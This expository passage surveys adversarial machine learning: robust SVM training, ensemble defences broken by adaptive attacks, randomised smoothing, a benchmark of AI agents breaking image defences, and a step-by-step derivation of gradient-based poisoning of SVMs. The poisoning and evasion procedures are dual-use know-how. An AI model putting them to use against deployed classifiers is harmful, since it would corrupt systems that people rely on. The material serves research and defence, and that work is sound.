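With K = 1, the spam message from the first example has s = 6 under the weights (6, 1, 1, 1, 1) and s = 2 under the even weights. The ordinary hinge loss is 0 for both filters, but the new loss is 2 for the uneven filter and still 0 for the even one.

Training now has a maximisation nested inside a minimisation. Globerson and Roweis remove the nesting by writing s as the smallest value of

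K·z + Σⱼ vⱼ, subject to vⱼ ≥ 0 and z + vⱼ ≥ y·wⱼxⱼ.

The solver can then minimise over z, v and w together, as in an ordinary SVM. However, the problem is much larger, because every training example has its own copy of v. With 1,000 emails and 1,000 words, there are about a million variables, compared with about 2,000 for an SVM.

Globerson and Roweis trained on only 50 handwritten digits per class and deleted up to 150 pixels at random from the test images. Their classifier's error rose more slowly than that of a linear SVM. On one set of spam, it beat the SVM even with nothing deleted. On another, its advantage disappeared after about 20 deletions, when both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class. The deletions were random, and Globerson and Roweis chose K using examples with the same number of deletions as the test set, so the tests are weak evidence of how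 the classifier would perform against a deliberate attacker. The method also doesn't account for attackers who add features, since an absent feature contributes nothing to s.

A more general approach starts from a 2009 result by Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, who showed that regularising an SVM is equivalent to training it on data with worst-case noise. Suppose an adversary can move the training points by a total L1 distance of c. Moving one point by ε raises its hinge loss by at most ε·maxⱼ|wⱼ|, so the total loss rises by at most c·maxⱼ|wⱼ|. The adversary achieves this by spending the whole budget on a point that already has a positive loss. Training against this adversary therefore means minimising

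Σᵢ max(0, 1 − yᵢg(xᵢ)) + c·maxⱼ|wⱼ|.

If the noise is limited in L2 distance instead, the penalty is the length of w, which an ordinary SVM keeps small. An ordinary SVM is therefore suited to defending against an adversary who changes every feature slightly, while limiting the largest weight is suited to defending against one who changes a few features a lot. *Secure Kernel Machines Against Evasion Attacks* likewise recommends choosing the regulariser according to the expected attack.

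### Bounded weights on Android malware

In *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017) applied this reasoning to Drebin, a linear SVM that detects Android malware from Boolean features such as whether an app requests a particular permission. Their version solves the usual SVM problem but keeps every weight between a lower and an upper bound. Training takes ordinary gradient steps and resets any weight outside this range to the nearest bound.

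The experiment compared the bounded SVM with plain Drebin and with an ensemble of 50 linear SVMs, each trained on 80 percent of the samples and half of the features. All three used 10,000 features and 30,000 training apps, with thresholds set so that 1 percent of benign apps raised false alarms. Without an attack, the ensemble did best, detecting more than 96 percent of the malware, and the bounded SVM did slightly worse than plain Drebin.

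The ranking of the classifiers changed under attack. When the attacker knew the weights, plain Drebin's detection rate fell to 60 percent after two feature changes, while the bounded SVM's fell that far only after fifteen. Demontis and colleagues describe this as an improvement of about ten times, though fifteen is 7.5 times two. The bounded SVM was also more secure than the ensemble.

The largest absolute weight averaged 2.5 for plain Drebin, 1 for the ensemble and 0.5 for the bounded SVM. These numbers overstate how much the ensemble evened out the weights, because averaging shrinks all of them, including those that don't matter to the attacker. Among the features that the attack changed most often, the heaviest had 0.25 percent of the total weight in plain Drebin, 0.19 percent in the ensemble and 0.04 percent in the bounded SVM. By this measure, feature bagging evened out the weights only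 a little.

Fifteen changes is also a small budget by current standards. A malware detection contest described in *DeepTrust* (2025) measures detection after 25, 50 and 100 changed features.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, tested what happens when the attacker can go much further. They trained detectors on Android apps from 2021, updated them every month with 400 new labels, and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. The attacker could add up to 100 fragments of code from benign apps, each of which could add several features, and the test computed their effect on the detector's features. These are the results for three linear detectors:

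| Linear detector | F1 without attack | Evaded, attacker knows the weights | Evaded, random fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SVM | 30.5% | 100% | 66.8% |
| Bounded weights | 26.9% | 100% | 68.5% |
| No negative weights | 23.6% | 0% | 0% |

The evasion rates count only malware that the detector caught before the attack. Bounding the weights makes each addition less useful to the attacker, but with this budget the attacker could add more. Bounding also made no real difference against random additions, as expected from the five-word example.

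Herzog and colleagues did not test a feature-bagged linear classifier. The closest model they tested was the restricted forest from Calzavara's team, which on these Boolean features amounted to 11 trees trained on separate sets of features. The attacker who knew the model evaded it every time.

In the detector without negative weights, no feature can lower the score, so adding features never helps the attacker, whatever the budget. But signs of a benign app no longer count in its favour, which lowers the detector's F1 score. Herzog and colleagues reduced this loss with MalSets, a neural network whose score also can't fall when features are added. It reached an F1 of 38.4 percent, higher than the plain SVM's, and no attack in the test evaded it. The guarantee covers only additions. Neither filter in the five-word example has negative weights, and the spammer evades both by removing words.

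## Do ensembles of neural networks resist evasion?

An average of linear classifiers is another linear classifier, but neural networks have curved boundaries, so an average of them can behave differently from every member. Researchers hoped that such ensembles would be hard to evade. If the networks err in different ways, an input altered to fool one should not fool the others, which would then outweigh the fooled network.

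A network that sorts images into ten classes computes ten raw scores, called logits, and converts them into probabilities that add up to 1. An ensemble usually averages its members' logits or probabilities and predicts the class with the highest average. Most tests use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and limit the L∞ change to each image. Their measure is accuracy under attack, the share of test images that the ensemble still labels correctly after the attacker alters them.

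### Attacking the average

An attacker who knows the networks can treat the ensemble as one large network, because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

∇[(1/K) Σₖ gₖ(x)] = (1/K) Σₖ ∇gₖ(x),

where K is the number of members and gₖ is member k's score for the correct class. The usual search is *projected gradient descent* (PGD), a relative of the search that Biggio and colleagues used on SVMs. It starts at a random point within the budget and repeats

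x ← Proj(x + α·sign(∇L(x))).

Here L is either the ensemble's loss on the correct label or the sum of the members' losses, so raising L makes a mistake more likely. Because of the sign function, each step moves every pixel up or down by the same amount α. Proj then brings any pixel outside the budget back within it. Each step takes about K times as much computation as a step against one network.

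Members of an ensemble can have different weaknesses and still be fooled by the same input. Suppose that lowering x₁ by one unit lowers member A's score by 5, and lowering x₂ by one unit lowers member B's score by 3. Both members give an input a score of 2, and the attacker can change each feature by up to 1. An attack designed for A lowers only x₁, which takes A's score to −3 and leaves B's at 2. The averaged gradient is (2.5, 1.5), so an attack on the average lowers both features. This takes the scores to −3 and −1, so it fools both members. An image has thousands of pixels, which gives an attacker many ways to combine changes like these.

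In practice, the members also share weaknesses. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, point out that networks trained separately on the same data often learn similar features, and that attacks transfer easily between similar networks. The overlap is only partial, since even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. But an attacker who can compute gradients through the whole ensemble can attack it directly instead of relying on transfer.

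### Do weak defences add up?

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) tested three combinations of defences against an attacker with full knowledge of each. It measured the average L2 change needed to evade them, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

The team that evaded PDF detectors with genetic search also proposed *feature squeezing*, which runs a network on an image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version. It flags the image if the three outputs disagree. The team reported 99.74 percent detection accuracy on handwritten digits, but against attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. He's team followed the gradients for the original and smoothed versions together and kept only altered images for which all three outputs roughly agreed. This worked on every image they tried. Their attack changed digits by an average of 1.38 against the undefended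 network, 3.86 against colour reduction alone and 4.76 against the combined defence.

On CIFAR-10, the corresponding figures were 0.21, 0.95 and 0.60. Fooling the combination should be at least as hard as fooling any one of its parts, so the search against colour reduction alone probably missed evasions closer to the original images.

Another defence combined a general digit classifier with 20 specialists, each trained on a subset of the classes. He et al. attacked it by adding up the losses of all the members that could output the wrong class they wanted. They fooled all of these members at once on every image, with an average change of 2.50, 81 percent more than for a single network. Part of the increase may come from forcing a particular wrong answer.

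The last combination flagged an image if any of three separately published detectors did. Evading it on CIFAR-10 raised the average change to the image only from 0.11 to 0.18. Images designed to evade one detector often evaded another, but how often depended on the detectors. Those designed to evade a detector by Metzen and colleagues also evaded one by Feinman and colleagues 92 percent of the time, while the reverse happened only 18 percent of the time.

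### Training for diversity

Pang and colleagues tried to make the members less alike by having them all give the correct class the highest probability but divide the rest differently among the wrong classes. For example, three networks shown a picture of a dog might each give "dog" a probability of 0.7. One would divide the rest among car, frog and ship, another among plane, truck and cat, and the third among bird, deer and horse. An attack that pushed one network toward "cat" would then have less effect on the others.

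To measure this diversity, they take each member's probabilities for the wrong classes, rescale them to a vector of length 1, and compute the squared volume that the vectors span. For two members, this is 1 − cos²θ, where θ is the angle between their vectors. It is 0 if both members give the wrong classes the same relative probabilities, and 1 if no wrong class gets probability from both. Training rewards the logarithm of this diversity, along with a term that keeps the averaged probabilities from concentrating entirely on one class.

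On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of three networks trained this way mislabelled 6.56 percent of clean images, compared with 6.78 percent for an ordinary ensemble. Under PGD with a budget of 0.01, its accuracy was 48.4 percent, compared with 23.4 percent for the ordinary ensemble.

Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the attack had stopped too early. At a budget of 0.02, the ensemble had apparently beaten a defence based on *adversarial training*, which trains networks on attacked images and has held up much better than most defences. PGD was also sometimes less effective than an almost identical attack that starts from the original image instead of a random point. Pang's team had used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel that started at one end of its permitted range could get no further than the middle.

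Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48 to 26 percent. Using 50 steps cut it to 20 percent, and 250 steps to 10 percent. Three random starts per image cut it to 7 percent. Tramèr's team then added an attack that follows the boundary toward the original image, as HopSkipJump does, and after a few repeats accuracy was 0 percent.

The penalty changed which wrong classes the members favoured on training images, but it did not directly limit how fast their predictions could change as an image changed.

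Tramèr and colleagues also broke two other ensembles. In one, each network makes a different yes/no prediction about the class, and the pattern of predictions identifies the class, as in an error-correcting code. The other takes a majority vote among three networks that store their numbers with different precision. The researchers offered to share their attacks with the designers of all thirteen defences they studied. One group did not respond, and the rest acknowledged that the attacks worked.

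Using codes may still have some value. Philippon and Gagné (2023) found in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* that redesigned code-based ensembles resisted adaptive attacks better than ordinary ensembles did, although most ensemble defences remained vulnerable.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when the slope gives no useful direction although evasions exist nearby. It made the neural networks in Biggio's 2013 test look secure. Rounding can also cause it. The error-correcting ensemble passed each raw score through a sigmoid and then took logarithms. At a raw score of 20, the sigmoid is 0.999999998, which standard 32-bit arithmetic stores as exactly 1, so the computed slope is 0. Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoids and logarithms from the version they attacked and used a loss based on the raw scores. Their attack,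 which also used several target classes and random starts, cut accuracy from a reported 57 percent to under 5 percent.

Some defences mask gradients on purpose. One, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values survive, so the loss consists of small plateaus separated by jumps. Its designers reported 50.0 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the slope over 20,000 random points around the image at each step. Their attack cut accuracy to 0.16 percent, which showed that the defence had made adversarial training less effective.

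### Ensemble everything everywhere

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) described an ensemble defence that appeared to match the best adversarially trained networks without adversarial training. The defence gave one network several noisy copies of each image at different resolutions. It then combined predictions from many of the network's layers, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had found that an attack on the final output often does less damage to the predictions from earlier layers.

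They also replaced the average, since one member with an extreme score can dominate it. Suppose three members give "dog" and "car" the logits (5, 3), (4, 3) and (0, 12), where the attacker has fooled only the last member. The averages are 3 and 6, so the ensemble predicts "car". Their rule, *CrossMax*, works as follows:

1. Subtract each member's highest logit from all its logits, which gives (0, −2), (0, −1) and (−12, 0).
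2. Subtract each class's highest value across the members. Both are already 0 here, so nothing changes.
3. Take the median for each class, which is 0 for "dog" and −1 for "car". The ensemble predicts "dog".

For the layers of a single network, they use a high-ranking value, such as the third highest, instead of the median.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported accuracy of about 72 percent on CIFAR-10 and 48 percent on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at a budget of 8/255. They also took it as a sign of robustness that attacks on the defence produced changes people could recognise, such as features of the target class.

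CrossMax makes gradients less useful because each class's score depends on only a few members' values, and these members change as the image changes. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) therefore attacked a copy that used an ordinary average, then used the resulting adversarial images against the real defence. They also averaged each gradient over many random draws, since the defence adds new noise each time it runs.

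On models trained with the released code, AutoAttack left 61.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. PGD with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54.0 percent, the transferred attack to 32.6 percent, and averaging over the noise to 27.5 percent. More steps, more averaging and a different loss reduced it to 11.3 percent. Keeping the better of two attacks for each image gave final accuracies of 10.9 percent on CIFAR-10 and 13.6 percent on CIFAR-100. Each test used 100 images.

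The first version of this evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) identified the error. The attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round measured its budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the total change could reach 160/255. Zhang's team acknowledged the mistake and published the corrected figures above.

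Fort's own attack, which stayed within the budget, left a larger version of the defence with more than 20 percent accuracy on CIFAR-100, though this figure is preliminary. Fort also argues that some successful attacks change what people see. At a lecture, the audience chose the same wrong labels as the network for two altered images. This is weak evidence because there were only two images and a short list of possible answers, and Zhang and colleagues found recognisable changes in only some of their altered images. The two sides still disagree about how much robustness remains, but both put it far below the original 48 percent.

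| Ensemble defence | Data and L∞ budget | Accuracy in the earlier test | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promoted diversity | CIFAR-10, 0.01 | 48.4% | 0% |
| Error-correcting codes | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 57% | Under 5% |
| Mixed precision | CIFAR-10, 0.031 | 13.5%, at a budget of 0.1 | 1.5% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-10, 8/255 (0.031) | 61.8% | 10.9% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | CIFAR-100, 8/255 (0.031) | 47.9% | 13.6% |

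For comparison, judging from Fort and Lakshminarayanan's figures, the best earlier models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, had about 73 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 42 percent on CIFAR-100 in August 2024. The leading models relied on adversarial training.

### How to tell that a search has failed

Several results in an evaluation suggest that the attack was too weak:

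- Accuracy keeps falling as the evaluator adds steps or random starts, as it did for Pang's ensemble. The search had not finished.
- The loss jumps up and down, and extra steps do not reliably raise it. This happened with k-Winners-Take-All.
- An attack transferred from another model beats a direct one, as with CrossMax.
- A single large step works better than many small ones.
- An attack designed for the defence does no better than one that ignores it.
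- A huge budget does not bring accuracy down to the level of guessing. The error-correcting ensemble supposedly kept nearly 40 percent accuracy at a budget of 0.5. That budget lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then get more than about one in ten right on ten equally common classes.

A search can also fail without any of these signs. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the attack from the original evaluation where they knew evasions existed. They retrained the network's last layer so that every input had a mislabelled neighbour within the budget, then ran the attack. The attack found the neighbour only 60 percent of the time.

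In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner recommend combining attacks image by image. If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the images, its accuracy is 50 percent against either attack alone but 0 percent against an attacker who tries both.

Tramèr and colleagues found that nearly all recent defences had undergone some adaptive testing, but that designers often reused an attack built for a different defence. Their advice is to start with plain gradient descent on the whole defence and add complications only when it fails. If one part has no usable slope, the attacker can run that part normally but use a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. If the defence is random, the attacker should average the gradient over many draws at every step. The loss also has to measure success, so that a higher loss always means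 a stronger attack. (Adaptive attacks have broken filters for poisoned training data too.)

The attack also needs checking. After correcting their mistake, Zhang's team saved the altered images and used a separate program to compare them with the originals and run the defence on them.

### Where averaging and chance do help

Averaging can give a certificate if the members are copies of one network that see different random noise. This method, *randomised smoothing*, adds Gaussian noise to an image perhaps a thousand times and predicts the class that the network outputs most often. Suppose the network gives the correct label with probability p when the noise has standard deviation σ. Moving the image by an L2 distance r can lower this probability to no less than

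Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The correct class therefore keeps its majority as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.32.

The certificate is useful only if the network is accurate on noisy images, so developers train it on them. The certificate also has a small chance of being wrong, because the defender estimates p from a limited number of draws. The certified radius is also modest. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74. Certifying that distance with σ = 0.25 would require the network to fail on no more than about two noisy copies in a trillion. More noise would extend the radius but hide more of the image.

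Without a certificate, averaging over noise can even make a classifier less robust. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (2017) compares one noisy run of a CIFAR-10 network with an ensemble of 50. The ensemble was about 8 percentage points more accurate against weak attacks but less accurate against strong ones. If 70 percent of noisy runs give the right answer, a vote among 50 is almost always right. But if only 30 percent do, the vote is almost always wrong, and a single run is more accurate.

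Choosing one member at random for each input can also help, if no single input within the budget fools them all. In the two-member example, suppose the attacker can change the features by a total of 1 instead of 1 each. Fooling A takes a change of more than 0.4 and fooling B takes more than 0.67, together more than 1, so the attacker cannot fool both. Changing x₁ by the full 1 takes A to −3 and the average to −0.5, which evades an averaging ensemble. If the defender picks A or B at random, the same input evades only half the time.

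Choosing a member at random works only if the attacker can't predict the choice or keep trying. Tramèr and colleagues found a randomised classifier that mislabelled unaltered images 5 to 10 percent of the time, so an attacker could resubmit an image until the classifier mislabelled it. Under the original budget of 1 per feature, one input fools both members, so a random choice gives no protection.

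### Can AI agents test defences?

In 2020 Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each defence needs its own attack. Language models have since begun to do part of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) collects 51 working implementations of published image defences and 24 simplified versions written as teaching exercises. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must write an attack that stays within the budget. The attack succeeds if it cuts the defence's accuracy to less than half of what it is on clean images.

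In that first version of the benchmark, the best agent against the 51 published defences used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of them. It got 31 to run in the required form, obtained usable gradients for 22, and made a one-step attack work on 13. When a defence masked its gradient, the agent never correctly identified a fix. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the programming library TensorFlow, often because the agents called functions that the old version lacks.

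The results improved within months. In the final version, from July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 broke 30 percent of the published defences and 79 percent of the exercises. All the agents together broke 37 percent of the defences and 87 percent of the exercises. Some implementations were simplified or poorly tuned, so breaking one does not always refute the original paper. The models are more than a year old, so the figures probably understate what agents can do today. In *Claudini* (2026), agents devised new attacks on language models, and these outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

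## How is a single poisoning point for an SVM computed?

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* showed in 2012 how an attacker can choose where to place a poisoning point without retraining the classifier for every possible position. The attacker adds one training point with a fixed label, calculates how the trained SVM would respond to a small shift of that point, and moves it in the direction that raises the hinge loss on validation data fastest.

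### A case on a line

Suppose two negative training points lie at −3 and −2, two positive ones lie at 2 and 3, and C is so large that the SVM allows no margin violations. The boundary is halfway between −2 and 2, at 0.

An attacker now plants a point at 1 and labels it negative. It is the negative point nearest to the positives, so the boundary moves to 1.5, halfway between 1 and 2. From there, each further unit that the planted point moves to the right would move the boundary by half a unit. This ends when the planted point reaches the positive point at 2, because no boundary can then separate the classes. (With an ordinary C it ends sooner. The planted point's α is 2/(2 − x_c)², where x_c is its position, and it reaches a cap of C = 10 at about 1.55.)

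The attacker can work out these rates without retraining. The two points on the edges of the margin score exactly +1 and −1:

2w + b = 1

x_c·w + b = −1

For x_c = 1, the solution is w = 2 and b = −3. If the planted point moves slightly, w and b have to change so that both equations still hold. Differentiating them with respect to x_c, and writing a prime for the derivative, gives

2w′ + b′ = 0

w + x_c·w′ + b′ = 0.

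At x_c = 1, the solution is w′ = 2 and b′ = −4, so the score of an input x changes at a rate of 2x − 4 as x_c increases. A positive validation point at 1.2 has a score of −0.6 and a hinge loss of 1.6, and its score falls at a rate of 1.6. Moving the planted point to 1.1 should therefore raise the loss to about 1.76, and retraining gives 1.78.

### The gradient in general

With many features and a kernel, the attacker does the same calculation with more unknowns. Call the planted point x_c and its label y_c. The attacker wants to maximise

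L = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖg(xₖ)),

where the sum runs over the validation points. Points with zero loss do not contribute to the slope, so the attacker leaves them out of the gradient. For the rest,

L′ = −Σₖ yₖg′(xₖ),

where the prime now means the derivative with respect to one feature of x_c.

The planted point affects the score of a validation point in two ways. It has its own term in the score, α_c y_c K(x_c, xₖ), and it also changes the solution that training finds for the other points. Reserve points keep an α of 0 and error vectors keep an α of C, so only the margin support vectors and b respond:

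g′(xₖ) = α_c y_c K′(x_c, xₖ) + Σⱼ αⱼ′yⱼK(xⱼ, xₖ) + b′,

where j runs over the margin support vectors.

The unknowns are the αⱼ′ and b′. They follow from the optimality conditions, which the SVM satisfies before and after the step. Every margin support vector scores exactly +1 or −1, and the sum of all αᵢyᵢ is 0. Differentiating these conditions gives

Σⱼ αⱼ′yⱼK(xⱼ, xₛ) + b′ = −α_c y_c K′(x_c, xₛ) for every margin support vector s

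Σⱼ αⱼ′yⱼ = 0.

With 20 margin support vectors, there are 21 linear equations in 21 unknowns. The coefficients on the left are the same for every feature of x_c, so the attacker can invert one matrix per step and use it for all 784 pixels of an image. Substituting the solution into g′(xₖ), and the result into L′, gives one entry of the gradient.

(The 2012 paper prints its final formula without the minus sign in front of the sum. Read literally, it would move the point downhill. Demontis and colleagues give a shorter version with the right sign.)

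These equations hold α_c constant, which is correct when the planted point is an error vector, with α_c = C. A point with the wrong label usually starts out as one. If the planted point is on the edge of the margin, as in the example on the line, α_c changes too, and the point's own condition gains an extra term like the w in the last equation of that example. The published formula omits this term, so it is exact only for error vectors. If the planted point is in reserve, α_c is 0, which makes the whole gradient 0.

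### A worked step in two dimensions

In a small example, the training set has positive points at (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) and a negative point at (−1, 0), with C = 1. The attacker copies the point at (0.5, 0) and labels the copy negative. After retraining, g(x) = x₁, so every input's score is its horizontal coordinate. The copy and its original are error vectors, while the points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are margin support vectors with an α of 0.5 each. A positive validation point at (0.2, 1) scores 0.2 and has a loss of 0.8.

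If the planted point moves to the right, its own term lowers the validation point's score by 0.2 per unit. But the α of each margin support vector rises by 0.5 per unit, which adds 0.2 back, so the score doesn't change. If the planted point moves up, the α values of the margin support vectors stay the same, because their vertical coordinates are 0 and a linear kernel gives K′ = 0 for both. The validation point's score falls by 1 per unit. The gradient of the loss is therefore (0, 1), and the attacker moves the point straight up.

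In a linear SVM, the margin support vectors typically cancel the effect of moving a planted error vector along the lines that join them, so only movement in other directions changes the weight vector w.

### Why the steps must be small

The derivation assumes that no training point changes kind during a step. If a margin support vector drops into reserve, or an error vector reaches the edge of the margin, the set of equations changes and so does the gradient. In the two-dimensional example, the prediction is exact until the planted point reaches a height of about 1.22, where it stops being an error vector:

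| Height of the planted point | Loss predicted from the first gradient | Loss after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 1.22 | 2.02 | 2.02 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 1.55 |

Beyond 1.22, moving further up reduces the damage. An attacker who took a single step of 2 would jump over the best position.

It is hard to predict how far the poisoning point can move in a given direction before some training point changes kind. Gradient methods usually handle this with a line search, which tries several step lengths and keeps the best. Here, however, each trial requires updating the SVM, and large steps make the update require more computation. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov therefore used a small fixed step. Demontis and colleagues later used a line search with up to 20 trials per step, and still typically needed about a hundred steps.

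### The algorithm

The attacker chooses which class to damage, called the attacked class, and gives the planted point the label of the other one. The search then runs as follows:

1. Train an SVM on the clean data.
2. Copy a point from the attacked class and flip the copy's label.
3. Update the SVM to include the planted point at its current position.
4. Compute the gradient of the validation loss and rescale it to length 1.
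5. Move the planted point by the fixed step along the gradient. If it leaves the permitted range, project it back.
6. Stop if the loss rose by less than a small constant. Otherwise, return to step 3.

The starting point must be well inside the attacked class's region. If it is too close to the side where its new label would be correct, it may become a reserve point, where the gradient is zero and the search stops.

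Step 3 does not require training from scratch. The method comes from Cauwenberghs and Poggio's 2001 paper, *Incremental and Decremental Support Vector Machine Learning*, which is also the source of the idea of differentiating the optimality conditions. The program adds a new point with an α of 0 and raises this α gradually, using linear equations much like those above to find the matching changes in b and the other α values. Before each increase, it calculates how far α can rise until the first point changes kind. It raises α by exactly that amount, updates the list of margin support vectors and continues. After a finite number of increases, the result is the same SVM that full training would produce.

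The incremental method can calculate these stopping places because it raises only one α, and everything else changes in proportion to it. Moving a planted point through the input space also changes the kernel values, so the poisoner has no such simple rule for calculating them.

### Kernels, and a box for the planted point

The gradient depends on the kernel only through K and K′. The kernel derivatives are the same as those used in evasion, with the poisoning point in place of the test input. An attacker can therefore poison a nonlinear classifier by moving an actual input. Earlier attacks on kernel methods constructed their points in the kernel's feature space, but an attacker can't submit such a point directly, and it may not correspond to any real input.

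With a linear kernel, the search needs a limit on where the planted point can go. The product x_c·xₖ grows as x_c moves away from the data, and the validation loss may keep rising with it, so the search may never stop on its own. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov confine the point to a box, with a lower and an upper bound on each feature. For images, the permitted pixel values already form such a box. With an RBF kernel, K approaches zero with distance, so a planted point far from all the data has little influence and the search tends to stay near the data.

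### The experiments

The first test used two Gaussian clouds in the plane, centred at (−1.5, 0) and (1.5, 0), with 25 training points and 500 validation points per class. Because the data had only two features, the researchers could check the search by brute force. They placed the poisoning point at positions throughout a square 10 units wide, trained an SVM for each position and mapped the resulting errors.

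The search for a poisoning point ended in a corner of the box it was confined to when the target was a linear SVM, and at a local maximum of the hinge loss when the target was an RBF SVM. That maximum was also where the classification error was highest. The error ranged from roughly 1 to 6 percent across the linear SVM's map and from about 2 to 3.5 percent across the RBF SVM's. The loss and the error peaked in similar places, which supports using the smoother loss to guide the search.

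The second test used MNIST digits, in the pairs 7 and 1, 9 and 8, and 4 and 0. For each pair, the researchers trained a linear SVM with C = 1 on 100 images, used 500 validation images to compute the attack, and measured the error on the two digits' MNIST test images. In the runs they show, a single planted image raised the test error from 2–5 percent to 15–20 percent. The lower figures already include the effect of the relabelled copy from which the search starts, so the increase came from moving that copy.

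The planted images came to look like blends of the original digit and the digit in the label. The lower stroke of a 7 labeled "1" became straighter, the bottom of a 9 labeled "8" became rounder, and a ring of noise appeared around the edge of a 4 labeled "0".

Each of these results is the best of five runs from different starting points, as Biggio and colleagues explain in a fuller account from 2014. They also planted several images one after another, without restarts, and averaged the results over random training sets. In that test, the attacker had to control at least 4 to 6 percent of the training data to reach an error of 15 to 20 percent, and the results varied widely from run to run. The average attack therefore needed several times as many images as the best one.

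The attack has a smaller effect in *Poisoning Attacks against Machine Learning models*, a worked example for SecML, a software library that implements the attack. The example uses an RBF SVM with two features and 100 training points. Planting 20 points reduces its accuracy on a 100-point test set from 94 to 88 percent, which is six more errors.

### Small training sets and full knowledge

The digit classifiers had 784 features but only 100 training images, which favours the attacker. Even if every training image were a margin support vector, the images could cancel changes to w in at most 99 independent directions, leaving at least 685 in which a planted error vector can shift it. Many of those directions make no difference to how real digits are classified, but having so many probably helps explain how one image could do so much damage, and may also explain why the attack had less effect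 in two dimensions.

A small C also limits what one point can do, because the gradient is proportional to α_c, which can't exceed C. Demontis and colleagues tested this on the digits 8 and 9 with 500 training images and up to 125 poisoning images. Among classifiers of the same type, those with weaker regularisation, which for an SVM means a larger C, were easier to poison.

The attacker in the 2012 tests knows the training data, the features and the learning algorithm. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov call this assumption generally unrealistic and present the results as a worst case. They did not test poison computed on a surrogate model. Demontis and colleagues found that such poison can also work on the real target.

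The attacker may find it harder to control the label, for example when a spam filter's users label the messages. Someone labelling a blurred blend of a 7 and a 1 might well call it a 7. The attacker must also turn the computed feature vector into a real input. This is easy for images, whose features are their pixels, but Biggio, Nelson and Laskov left it as an open problem for data such as email.

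### Is the point that the search finds the best one?

Gradient ascent finds a local maximum, and only the two-dimensional maps showed how that maximum compared with other possible attack points. The 2012 attack optimises multiple points one at a time, so it may miss combinations that do more damage. Its results are therefore a lower bound on the damage an attack could do.

Exact solvers can find provably optimal attacks on small problems. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) does this for a linear SVM by writing the attack as a mixed-integer program, with a limit of one hour per problem. Larger problems are often intractable.

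Logistic regression has a smooth loss, so its training points do not fall into separate kinds and one equation describes the trained weights. Searching for poisoning points is still hard. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, kept this equation as a constraint instead of differentiating it, so that a solver could search over the planted points and the weights together. They rewrote the problem so that the only difficult parts left were products of two bounded variables. On eight data sets, this gave much tighter upper limits on the damage that any attack of a given size could do. Local search found attacks that reduced performance on most of the data sets, but the solver still had difficulty proving that an attack was optimal.

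*Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022) applies the same gradient idea to training labels. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) uses the optimality conditions for defense, to prove that poisoning within a budget cannot change a prediction. For attackers, the main drawback is the computation needed to update the classifier at every step. According to *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025), this has made heuristic attacks appealing.

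## Are there cheaper ways to find poisoning points?

An attacker can compute a poisoning gradient for an SVM by solving equations for only the margin support vectors. In most other models, every weight changes when the poisoning point moves, so the equations have to cover all the weights.

For a model with p weights, the attacker needs three quantities, all computed at the trained weights:

- v is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the weights.
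- H, the *Hessian*, is the p × p matrix of the training objective's second derivatives with respect to the weights.
- M holds the rates at which the training gradient changes as each feature of the planted point x_c changes.

The gradient of the validation loss with respect to x_c is then

−M H⁻¹ v.

For example, suppose a model has one weight and training minimises ½(w − x_c)² + ½w². The first term is the loss on the planted point and the second is the regulariser. Their sum is smallest at w = x_c/2. Here H = 2 and M = −1, so the formula gives v/2. This is correct, because moving x_c by one unit moves the weight by half a unit.

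*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) notes that computing and inverting H takes time proportional to p³ and memory proportional to p². For a small image network with p = 450,000 weights, H alone would take up about 800 gigabytes.

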